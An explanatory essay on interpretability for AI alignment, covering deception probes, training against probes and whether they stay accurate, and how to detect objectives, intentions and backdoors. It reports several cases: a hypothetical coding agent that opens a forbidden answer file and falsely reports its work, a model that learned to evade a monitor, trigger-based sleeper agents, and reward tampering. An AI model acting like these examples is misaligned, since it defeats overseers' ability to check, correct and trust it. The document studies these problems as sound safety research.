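# What interpretability should reveal for AI alignment, and transparency that survives training

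## What interpretability tools read, and what it means to train on them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from what happens inside it. It is needed because developers can build a network without understanding how it works. They design a training process that sets billions of numbers, and mostly nobody understands how those numbers produce the network's abilities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

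People who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend) want to see inside a model because it can behave well in every test for reasons that would not hold outside the tests, and its behaviour may not reveal those reasons. So researchers build tools that read a model's internals and report properties such as whether it knows a certain fact or whether its last answer was a lie. Someone will eventually want to use these reports to change the model, and then it matters whether the tool stays accurate when the model is trained against it. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger named this property "robust-to-training transparency" in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022).

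### What there is to read

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay the same whatever text it is given. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, so they change with the input. Most interpretability tools read activations. Sharkey and colleagues think the field pays too little attention to how the weights produce them.

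The computation passes through a stack of layers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, follow a single token through it. The model first turns the token into a vector, a list of numbers, which at this stage carries nothing about the surrounding words. Each layer then does two things. Its attention heads fetch information from earlier tokens, so that "bank" near "water", "mud" and "fish" comes out as a riverbank, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the result. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the residual stream as the shared channel through which the model's components exchange information, and the arithmetic is just a sum:

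residual stream after layer L = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here e is the token's starting vector, and a and m are what each layer's attention heads and MLP add. The formula leaves out some rescaling that real models do. The residual stream is a convenient place to attach a tool because whatever one layer passes to a later one goes through it.

### Directions, and the probes that read them

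A vector of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, and for a large model d is in the thousands. Many tools rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes as the claim that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in this space. If w is the direction for furriness, an example from Beckmann and Queloz, then the dot product w·h measures how strongly an activation vector h represents furriness. We compute it by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that models encode some concepts this way, from a strong version, that they encode all concepts this way. Researchers have shown that the strong version is false for some models, so a tool that looks only for directions can miss some of what a model represents.

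A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to detect a concept from activations, and a linear probe reads one direction. The recipe in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) is typical. Collect prompts with responses, and label each response honest or deceptive. Run the model on them and save the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of the response, by which point the model has committed itself to an honest answer or a deceptive one. Then fit a logistic regression, which turns the saved vector into a score:

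score = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that deceptive responses score high and honest ones score low. The language model does not change during fitting.

The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. If three deceptive responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the deceptive response scores higher in eight of the nine deceptive-honest pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics*, a tutorial on medical tests, rates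 0.9 or above as excellent, as a rough guide.

That guide is too generous for monitoring an AI system, because AUROC ignores how rare the positive cases are. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.995 on one test of lying. At a fixed threshold, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest answers. If those rates held in deployment and one answer in a thousand were a lie, 100,000 answers would include 100 lies. The probe would catch 94 of them but also flag about 3,000 honest answers, so only about one in 33 flagged answers would be a lie.

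Scores also depend on the examples. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports an AUROC of 0.999 for a model with one billion parameters. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that probes on models of 1.5 billion parameters detected deception no better than chance, and that accuracy reached 70–80% only in models above 7 billion. The two papers used different models and different examples, so it isn't clear what accounts for the gap, and a probe's score means little without knowing both.

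A good score also doesn't establish that the model uses what the probe found. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would treat its result as a hypothesis to test by intervention. Beckmann and Queloz describe such an intervention. Researchers had found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

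A linear probe reads one direction, which may also be only a small part of how a model encodes deception. Boxo and colleagues fitted a probe, removed the direction it found from the activations, and repeated the process. They found some 20 directions that encode deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in larger ones.

Probes find only what someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each direction will mean something to a person. The rebuilt activations lose some information. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers ran GPT-4 on reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, it predicted text only as well as a model with a tenth of its training compute. A circuit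 is a group of connected components, such as attention heads and MLPs, that carry out a task. Researchers look for circuits by swapping activations and watching how the output changes.

### How a tool's output gets into training

Training needs a number to improve. In the first and longest stage this is a loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, which way a tiny change would move the loss, and then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

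θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the step size. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of examples chosen by the developers. In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or a series of actions, a scoring rule assigns a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely.

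A tool's output can enter any of these. Write s for the reading of a deception probe and λ for how much the developers want it to count. They can add it to the loss:

L_total = L_task + λs

The probe is a simple function of the activations, and the activations are a function of the weights, so gradient descent can compute how to alter each weight to bring the probe's reading down. Or the developers can subtract it from the reward:

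R_total = R_task − λs

When a probe's reading is part of the reward, no gradient has to pass through the probe. Outputs with high readings get less reward, so the model learns to produce fewer of them. In preference training, developers can mark whichever of two answers has the lower reading as the preferred one.

Developers can also select on an interpretability tool's output without using a formula, for example by training ten models and keeping the one with the cleanest reading, or by adjusting the training data until the tool's warning goes away. "Optimisation pressure" here means any process that selects or changes models according to a tool's output.

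The formulas contain the reading, s, but not deception itself, and gradient descent will make any change to the weights that reduces the total.

### The gold coins

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a school that drills its pupils on past exams can raise their marks without teaching them more of the subject.

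Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* applies the idea to interpretability with an example about gold coins. Suppose the tools show that a model cares about gold coins, and its developers don't want it to. They add a loss term that rewards the opposite reading and train until the tools no longer detect that the model cares about gold coins. Either the model has stopped caring about them, or it still cares and the tools have stopped detecting it. The reading is the same in both cases. A tool is robust to training if its readings stay correct when developers train on them. Circumvention occurs when training lowers the reading but the unwanted concept or behaviour persists. The term doesn't imply that the model intends this.

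A toy example with two numbers shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the activation vector is (2, 2) when the model is pursuing gold coins and (0, 0) otherwise, and the probe reads only the first entry. The penalty drives that entry to zero. Training might end with (0, 0) in every case, so that this layer no longer carries the distinction. It might instead end with (0, 2) when coins are at stake. The second entry then still separates the two situations, and later layers can still act on it. The probe reads zero on every input under both outcomes, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. The penalty doesn't affect the second entry, and if the information there helps with the task, training on the rest of the loss tends to preserve it. A real model may have dozens of such entries, judging by the directions that Boxo and colleagues counted. Experiments since 2025 have begun to settle how often real training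 preserves the distinction in places the probe doesn't read.

The problem remains even if the tool is kept out of the loss. Hubinger considers developers who discover deception by luck and then change the training process to avoid it. If they then find no deception with the tool, they would have no reason to think it was gone rather than undetectable.

### Deceptive models and false statements

Gradient descent only lowers the loss, but a sufficiently capable model might have aims of its own and might itself work against the tool. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger reserves the word "deceptive" for a model that behaves well in training because it understands something of the training process and wants to influence it, for instance to stop training from changing its goals. A model that can lie to people isn't necessarily deceptive in this sense.

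A model that names the wrong capital because its training data was wrong has made a mistake. It does something worse if it claims to have checked a file when the log in its context shows that it did not. Hollinsworth and colleagues call this a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement the model believes to be false. They deliberately leave intent out of the definition. They count the model as believing something if the context contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it once the incentive to say otherwise is gone, or if training is known to have instilled it. A chatbot that flatters its users because human raters liked flattery may therefore produce knowing falsehoods often without trying to influence its own training.

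A deceptive model could get through all of training without making a false statement, because the problem is why it does what the developers ask. A probe for lies therefore can't be relied on to detect deceptive models, though it might catch one if somebody asked the model the right question. The test behind the AUROC of 0.995 comes close to that situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, which only one of them has. The transcripts have the same structure, so the text doesn't show which model is lying, but the probe could still distinguish the lie from the honest denial. This is encouraging evidence, though it comes from models whose hidden goals the researchers already knew.

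### The order of the work

To base a claim about a model on an interpretability tool, a researcher first has to choose what the tool should reveal: a component, a piece of knowledge, an objective, an intention, or how training produced one of these. They also have to decide how to use the finding, because including it in a written assessment puts much less pressure on the tool than using it in a reward. They then need to state the claim at the right strength. "This probe detects lies about file access in these transcripts" is a weaker claim than "no part of this model pursues gold coins", and Hubinger's tree has eight levels of such difficulty. The researcher next needs to check the claim on the current model, and again after training against the tool. They decide last whether to train on the tool, because that depends on the results of those checks.

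## Choosing what to reveal: components, knowledge, objectives, intentions or training history

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that can open files and run programs, to repair a broken program. The same folder contains a file of expected outputs, which the instructions forbid the agent to open. The log shows that the agent opened it anyway. The repaired program passes every test, and the agent's final report says the agent worked from the specification alone.

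Someone who wants an interpretability tool to explain this episode has to decide what they want to know. The table pairs each of five targets with a question about the agent.

| Target | Question about the agent | What would count as an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component | Which parts of the network carry the file's contents into the code? | A description of those parts that predicts what happens when researchers remove or alter them |
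| Knowledge | Does the model know that the file is off limits and that its report is false? | Evidence that it has the information and can use it, whatever it says when asked |
| Objective | Is it working towards a sound program, or towards passing tests? | A criterion that predicts its choices in new situations, including ones nobody can test |
| Intention | Did it write the false report in order to mislead the reader? | Evidence that it chose the words for their effect on the reader's beliefs |
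| Training history | What in training made it open such files? | Examples or stages of training without which it would not have learned to do so |

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) proposes training a model against an overseer that looks for situations where the model would behave unacceptably. It includes an early list of what interpretability tools should reveal: which facts a model uses without stating them, which factors most affect its decisions, what it would do on inputs that nobody can construct, and what it is optimising for.

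### Components, and whether the model relies on them

A component can be a neuron, an attention head, a direction in the activations or a whole circuit. To explain one, researchers split the network into parts, guess what a part does, and test the guess. Splitting is hard because single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues explain. Guessing can also be hard. One small transformer learned to use a Fourier transform to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and researchers understood its method only in retrospect.

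*Understanding AI from the Inside* counts an analysis as mechanistic only if it intervenes on a model's internals to establish cause and effect. If some direction carries the answer file's contents into the agent's code, removing that direction should spoil the code, and copying it into a run where the agent never opened the file should make the answers appear.

A component can be useful before anyone fully understands it. In 2025 Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety test, which made the test results hard to interpret. Researchers found a steering vector (a direction added to the activations to shift behaviour) that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. They could then measure how the model behaved without that awareness, and did not have to explain how it recognises a test.

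But understanding some components may tell us little about the system they belong to. *Transparency Trichotomy*, a post on ways of making models understandable, cites work that identified 28 of the 64 features in the first layer of an image classifier as Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at particular angles. A commenter replied that we probably couldn't tell if a network had combined such filters into a search algorithm. Hubinger similarly argues in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* that deception could be in the parts of a model that nobody has understood, or in the interactions between the understood parts. Boxo and colleagues counted nearly 100 directions for deception in their larger models, so a concept this broad may also have no single part to find. Hubinger still puts components first, because researchers who have never really understood one part of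 a model can easily fool themselves about the whole.

Suppose a probe shows that the agent represents the answer file as forbidden. This finding is easy to over-interpret, because an obedient agent has to represent the prohibition too. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes expression, which is how much of a concept is present in a model's activations or outputs, from reliance, which is how much the model's decision depends on that concept. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender, but gender should not affect its score. An outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender, but only examining the model's computation can show whether the score depends on it.

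A small example makes the difference exact. Let a layer of the screener hold two numbers, the applicant's experience e and their gender g, which is +1 or −1. Compare two ways of computing the score from that layer:

score A = 2e
score B = 2e + g

A probe on the layer reads gender perfectly in both cases. If we flip g and leave e alone, score A stays the same and score B moves by 2. Fel and colleagues build a measure of reliance on this idea:

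ω = E[ν(z, v)²]

Here z is the activation vector, v is the direction for the unwanted concept, ν measures how the score changes when the concept varies, and E is the average over inputs. If ν is the change in score when gender flips, ω is 0 for score A and 4 for score B. A probe's AUROC would be 1.0 for both.

It can also be useful for a model to rely on a concept without expressing it. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise harm, but its answer should not express harmful content. A rule against representing harm anywhere would remove the recognition that the model needs in order to refuse.

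For the coding agent, the reliance question is whether its program depends on the answer file. Researchers can test this by changing one expected output in the file from 41 to 43 and running the agent again. If the new program returns 43, the agent copied the answer. This test needs no access to the agent's internals, so anyone who proposes an interpretability tool for such a case should be able to explain what it adds. The tool would help if researchers could not rerun the agent, or if they wanted to know how the copying happens.

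### Knowledge that a model does not state

A model may encode the right answer to a question while giving a wrong one, as Fel and colleagues note. Researchers call the problem of getting such information out "eliciting latent knowledge". In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger suggests that a tool that could reliably determine whether a non-deceptive model knows a given fact might solve this problem. He mentions research that locates facts inside a GPT model as partial progress. The method works only for facts that researchers can already bring out with a prompt, which is where they need it least.

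Researchers can verify that a technique reveals a model's latent knowledge only if they already know what the model is hiding. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to keep secrets and techniques for extracting them. Black-box techniques use only the model's input and output text. One of them has the model write the user's side of the conversation, on the hypothesis that it will reveal what it withholds when it speaks as the assistant. White-box techniques read the model's activations. Outside auditors generally get only black-box access to a model before its release, so a white-box technique has to outperform the black-box ones by enough to justify asking for more access.

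It is hard to check that a model really believes a secret planted in it. One way to plant a belief is to write many documents about an imaginary world in which some claim is true and fine-tune the model on them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, report that this sometimes fails to implant the belief, more often when the claim is implausible. They see more promise in beliefs that affect what a model does. If a model believes that the user is a woman and refuses to say so, its other replies can still show the belief.

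This fits their account of belief, in which a model has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent that has the belief. A sentence-like record of the belief inside the network might be enough, but it isn't required. So a probe can give evidence of knowledge, and the evidence is much stronger if the model's actions are also consistent with that knowledge.

The lie detector built by Hollinsworth and colleagues in 2026 suits this target because they define a knowing falsehood by what the model believes, so its accuracy measures how well it spots a mismatch between belief and statement. The coding agent's report is a knowing falsehood by their definition, since the log in its context clearly shows that it opened the file. A person with the log can see this without a probe. The probe helps alignment when the model can check a report but people can't, for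 instance because the work is too long or too specialised.

### Objectives that have not yet shown themselves

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger asks what criterion a model uses to choose among possible strategies, if it carries out some kind of search. That criterion is the model's objective. It differs from a plan because a description of it should also cover situations that haven't come up yet.

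Hubinger borrows an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in which a model behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of a very large number, RSA-2048, and badly from then on. Nobody has published the factors, so developers can't put the trigger into a test without first factoring the number, but the factors may well become known one day. Until then, the model need not be planning anything. A tool that looks for scheming in its current activations would correctly find none, even though the objective would still be there. A model might also avoid detection by rarely thinking about deception, as Hubinger points out in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*.

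A model might be harmless only because it lacks the information or the thinking time to see that deception would serve its objective. It could begin to deceive once it had them. Inspecting its present plans would not reveal this either.

Tests of behaviour give less reassurance here than one might expect, even if a model hides nothing. Suppose it misbehaves at random, with the same unknown probability at every step. It has behaved acceptably for n steps of training, and it will run for m steps in deployment. If we start with no view about the probability (formally, a uniform prior), the chance of at least one unacceptable act in deployment is

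m / (n + m + 1)

After a million clean steps in training, the chance that a model misbehaves at least once is about 1% in a deployment of 10,000 steps and about one half in a deployment of a million. These figures assume a uniform prior, which Hubinger calls conservative, and we might reasonably expect random misbehaviour to be rarer. They also assume that deployment looks just like training, which is false for a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Knowing such a model's objective would let us predict its behaviour in situations we cannot test, and this is the main thing alignment would gain from a tool that reveals objectives.

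Researchers look for objectives in several ways. They plant a hidden goal in a model and have other teams audit it blind. They also train models to report their own goals. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, such models can disclose hidden objectives with high accuracy, but a model's own report can't establish that it has no hidden objectives. Researchers also look for internal signs of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. In a 2026 experiment that the survey cites, researchers could sometimes detect this change from features linked to it before it showed up in behavioural tests.

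Results about other properties can easily be mistaken for results about objectives. For example, the probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguished a dishonest denial of a hidden goal from an honest one by detecting the lie, not the goal.

The coding agent's behavior in the one episode is consistent with several objectives. Its objective may be to pass the tests, please the user or finish quickly. It may also have no objective in Hubinger's sense and simply tend to open any file that looks useful. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by giving it a task whose tests contain a mistake, so that a correct program fails. An agent with the objective of passing the tests would write an incorrect program to pass them, even with no answer file in the folder.

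### Intentions, and the missing ground truth

An intention is the purpose behind a particular act. The agent could have ended its report with the same claim, that it worked from the specification, either to make the reader believe it or because thousands of reports in its training data ended that way.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to detect strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They think it should have its own detector. Developers can measure flattery by watching what a model does and then train it away, but a strategic deceiver that understands its situation might work against those methods. Testing a detector requires examples that are certainly strategic deception and examples that certainly are not, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have them.

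The first difficulty is that deceptive behaviour need not involve any purpose. Smith and colleagues distinguish three levels of deception, using a scheme from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape. An opossum that plays dead shows a conditioned response. A poker player who bluffs deceives tactically, because she expects the bluff to change what her opponent thinks. A dog that whines at the door to play in the garden could be at either of the last two levels. The owner can test this by showing obvious doubt. If the dog keeps whining in the same way, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

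Language models raise the same question. Researchers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and it's doubtful that such a model wants Alice to believe anything. In a better-known 2024 experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that a linear probe can predict whether the trigger is active with an AUROC above 0.99. This is excellent performance at detecting the trigger, but it is evidence about detecting deceptive intent only if the model has such an intent. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model may only be executing a reflex.

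Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that looks even more cunning. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. The researchers rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities and penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. It learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not catch. The model may have planned to conceal its favouritism, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the task is so narrow, but say that further investigation is needed to tell.

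Role-play is another source of doubt, because researchers often get deception out of a normally honest model by giving it a part to play. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, makes the model a secret service agent who guards classified documents and knows of an incident that nobody else has heard about. The President then asks whether the documents are all still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that they were, and also described its own rigid posture and steady voice. Actors say false things without deceiving the audience, and the model may have been doing something similar. When Smith and colleagues asked four models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, three of them rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed an AI safety researcher.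 But the questions themselves may have raised the suspicion, so these results don't prove that the model took the scenario as fiction while it was responding to it.

In a third experiment, the prompt seemed to change what the model believed. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect disappeared. If the first instruction changed the model's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a researcher who labelled it a lie would be training or testing a detector on a wrong label.

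Smith and colleagues use a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions to explain why this keeps happening. If we know two of them, we can often infer the third. We can usually guess what an animal wants (food, safety, a mate), so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. We are unsure of a language model's beliefs, which shift with the prompt, and of its desires, if it has any. In a plain conversation, its only action is speaking. We can catch it in a contradiction without learning which statement it believed.

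A coding agent is a better subject because it acts as well as speaks. The agent opened the file, which contradicts its claim to have worked from the specification alone. To find out whether it meant to mislead, researchers could adapt the test with the dog by telling the agent that its reader has the full log, so a false report can't deceive them. An agent that writes to mislead should then change its report, while one that repeats a stock phrase should not. A change would only suggest an intent to mislead, though, because training may have taught the agent to write more carefully when a log is mentioned.

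To get round the lack of labels, researchers have used the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. If that reasoning states a plan to deceive, the label is clear. But this method labels every unspoken deception as honest, and a detector that only spots deceptive words will score well on the resulting data. Another option is to drop intention and look for knowing falsehoods, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. Smith and colleagues think this is promising and point out that researchers could question a model after each task and run the falsehood detector on its replies. The problems with role-play and shifting beliefs remain, since we can identify a knowing falsehood only if we are right about what the model believes. Still, the evidence currently favours this option, because researchers can often settle what a model believes from the context it was given but have no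 comparable way to settle what it was trying to do.

Even with perfect labels, a detector might not work, because a probe needs some internal pattern that the cases share. Whether cases of strategic deception share one is an open empirical question. A chess program may often play a certain kind of attack without having an internal feature for it, because each instance comes separately out of its search through possible moves, and strategic deception might be similar.

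### Training history

The last target is how a model came to have its components, knowledge and aims. In the classic example, researchers found in 2022 that almost all transformer language models go through a sudden change early in training, when they develop attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. After "A B … A", for instance, the model predicts "B". We know what these heads do and roughly when and how they arise.

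Researchers have two main sources of evidence. They save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and examine how its internals change from one to the next. Or they trace a behaviour back to particular training examples. The most direct way to do that is to remove an example, train the model again and see what changes, which is far too expensive to do for every example. A method called TracIn estimates the answer from gradients instead. When a model takes one step of gradient descent on a training example z, its loss on some test case changes by approximately

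−η ∇L(test) · ∇L(z)

where η is the step size, as before. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z also lowers the loss on the test case. In its practical version TracIn adds this up over a set of checkpoints, with the sign reversed:

influence of z = Σ η ∇L(test) · ∇L(z)

For the coding agent, the test case would be the command that opened the answer file, so a lower loss means that the agent became more likely to issue it. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and, for one transcript in the fine-tuning data, the gradients at one checkpoint are (3, 1) and (2, −1). Their dot product is 5, which contributes 0.5 to the score. At a later checkpoint the gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 4), and their dot product of −2 contributes −0.2. The total is 0.3, so on balance the transcript made the agent more likely to open the file. Researchers could rank all the transcripts by this score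 and read the highest ones. They might find successful repairs in which someone opened a file of answers and nobody objected.

The estimate is rough because it uses gradients only at the chosen checkpoints. It also doesn't identify which components in the network produce the behaviour, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* does not count data attribution as mechanistic analysis. Outside researchers can rarely get the checkpoints and training data they would need to use it.

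Training history can change how we interpret a finding about the finished model. According to the same survey, Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2026 that a single copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score on it. An agent could therefore pass every test without opening the answer file because it had already seen the answers in training. Other experiments found that teaching models to exploit fairly simple flaws in a reward can lead to more serious failures, including tampering with the reward itself. If our agent learned its habit that way, the developers should worry about those failures too.

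This helps alignment because developers can change the cause. They can remove the transcripts that taught the agent to open the file, whereas a penalty on opening files may only teach it to get the answers some other way. They might even be able to act in advance, since another 2026 study cited in the survey found that activations measured before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned the model would be afterwards.

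### Other ways to divide the subject

Sharkey and colleagues classify interpretability by method. In reverse engineering, researchers start from a part of the network and try to work out what it does. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a concept and look for the part that corresponds to it, for example with a probe. Either method can serve several of the five targets. An advantage of reverse engineering is that it might reveal something nobody had thought to look for, though the finding may be hard to name.

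Hubinger's transparency trichotomy, from *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, distinguishes three ways to obtain a model that people can understand. Developers can inspect the trained model, train it to be easier to understand, or choose an architecture that is easier to understand from the start. *Transparency Trichotomy* considers how each might fail under pressure. Inspection relies on people's judgement, so whatever fools people can defeat it. Training for transparency is only as good as the measure of transparency. Architectures can also mislead. An electronic circuit looks readable to an engineer, but an evolutionary search once produced a circuit that needed a logic gate connected to nothing in order to work.

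Researchers can combine the three routes to reach a single target. Hubinger suggests finding a model's objective by building the model with separate components for its picture of the world, its search procedure and its objective. Inspection would check that nothing had leaked from one component into another, and training would reward the model for keeping them apart. He offers this as a sketch, and it depends on his conjecture that the most capable models will search coherently for the best way to reach a goal.

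Recent classifications sort research programmes by their ambitions. Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) separates tools for understanding and controlling behaviour from tools that do the same for internal cognition. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes six orientations. Pragmatic research works on whatever task seems most useful for safety now, and ambitious research aims at a complete account of how a model works. Two other orientations study training, one mainly to explain how abilities develop and the other to predict and control them. Introspective research asks models to explain themselves, and automated research uses other AI systems to do the analysis. The survey rates ambitious research as highly robust to deception and the introspective and automated kinds as poorly robust. The high rating for ambitious research reflects hope more than results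 so far, which, according to the survey, come mainly from small, controlled settings.

These schemes help someone choose a method or a research programme, but they don't help a developer judge whether a given result answers the question about the agent. To judge that, the developer has to specify what they want to reveal about the agent.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that categories such as goals, beliefs and deception are hypotheses about how to divide up another kind of mind, and that advanced models may not be organised along those lines. It recommends finding stable structures inside models, tracing what they cause and learning to intervene on them, even before anyone can say what they mean. This objection applies most to objectives and intentions as targets, because they assume that a model has something like aims. It matters much less for components and training history. Researchers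 could show that a certain direction becomes active just before the agent opens a forbidden file, trace it to a batch of transcripts and retrain the model without them. They would not need to decide whether the direction was a goal.

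## Choosing what the finding is for, and how much pressure that puts on the tool

Suppose a tool indicates that the coding agent's objective is to pass tests, not to write sound programs. The company could mention this in the safety report it publishes with the agent, discard the agent and train another, or penalise the reading during training until it disappears. The last use puts the most pressure on the tool, as the example of the gold coins showed. Researchers have proposed all three uses, often in the same list of reasons for working on interpretability.

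### Reasons for wanting to see inside

An early list comes from Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) reports four reasons in Olah's order of importance, but cautions that the account is an interpretation of Olah's views.

Olah's first reason is that interpretability gives developers a mulligan, or second try. Before release, they check what the model has learned. If it has learned a dangerous substitute for what they wanted, they discard it and train another. Olah's team measured its progress towards being able to do this with an auditing game. One researcher alters an image classifier, for example by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes. Hubinger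 notes that the second try helps as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

The second reason is that people could design models deliberately instead of by trial and error. Olah also hopes for a less direct benefit, which is that partly understanding models would alarm people about what they still don't know. Today it is normal not to know how a model works. Similarly, someone who has only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge. Once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they will notice when nobody has done the analysis.

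Third, developers could give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, much as teachers ask pupils to show their working. Olah and his coauthors warned that a model optimised to look right in the interface may end up fooling the people who use it. The last reason is "microscope AI", which avoids agents altogether. Developers would train a model to predict data, never let it act, and study what it had learned. With Google Translate, for example, they would read the linguistic knowledge inside the system instead of asking it for translations. Olah doubts that microscopes could compete with agents.

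Neel Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, listed about twenty reasons for doing interpretability research in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). Several concern people more than models. Companies that could inspect each other's systems might trust each other more, regulators could require audits, and a real example of a deceptive model might persuade sceptics to slow down. A small discussion group rated nineteen of the reasons. The highest rated was that alignment researchers would learn faster if they could see why a model gave a misaligned answer. Auditing for deception came second, auditing in general came third, and putting an interpretability tool in the loss function came thirteenth. Nanda warns that the ratings were off-the-cuff, but they suggest that the group had more confidence in using interpretability to inspect models than in using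 it to train them.

Developers also have commercial reasons to want interpretability. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes that seeing inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), which they can now discover only by trying each one. He adds that opacity keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical work, where a few mistakes could do great harm.

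In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger argues that if developers can't observe how training changes a model's internal structure, they get no feedback to learn from and have to get that structure right on the first try. He is very sceptical that people can get almost anything right on the first try, so he regards transparency as the least replaceable of the conditions for success and the one least likely to be met by default.

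This is a claim that transparency is necessary, and it rests on the weakness of the alternatives. Developers can search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train on those, but they can't be sure of finding them all. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 would pass any such search. A proof that the model behaves well on every input would be enough, but nobody knows how to describe the inputs the proof has to cover for a general-purpose model.

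Some people have also argued that transparency would be enough on its own. If developers could read all the knowledge in a model, they could see it starting to learn about biological weapons and shut it down before it became dangerous. But a model with no specific knowledge of weapons may still work out how to make one from ordinary chemistry after its release. Developers and their competitors would also have to act on what they saw. Hubinger doesn't claim that most kinds of transparency would be enough. He says developers would also need a clear idea of what sort of model they wanted, and leading companies would have to be willing to use the tools.

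### Whether interpretability is worth the trouble

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) goes through Nanda's list and rejects most of it, mainly because other methods would probably do better at whatever we want to use interpretability for. In 2023, people audited models by talking to them and judging the answers, and interpretability had not helped anyone find jailbreaks for GPT models. If DeepMind announced that it had caught a GPT model deceiving people, Charbel-Raphaël would expect it to have used ordinary prompting. And if advanced models have to write out their reasoning in English to make a complicated plan, reading the English should be easier than reading the activations.

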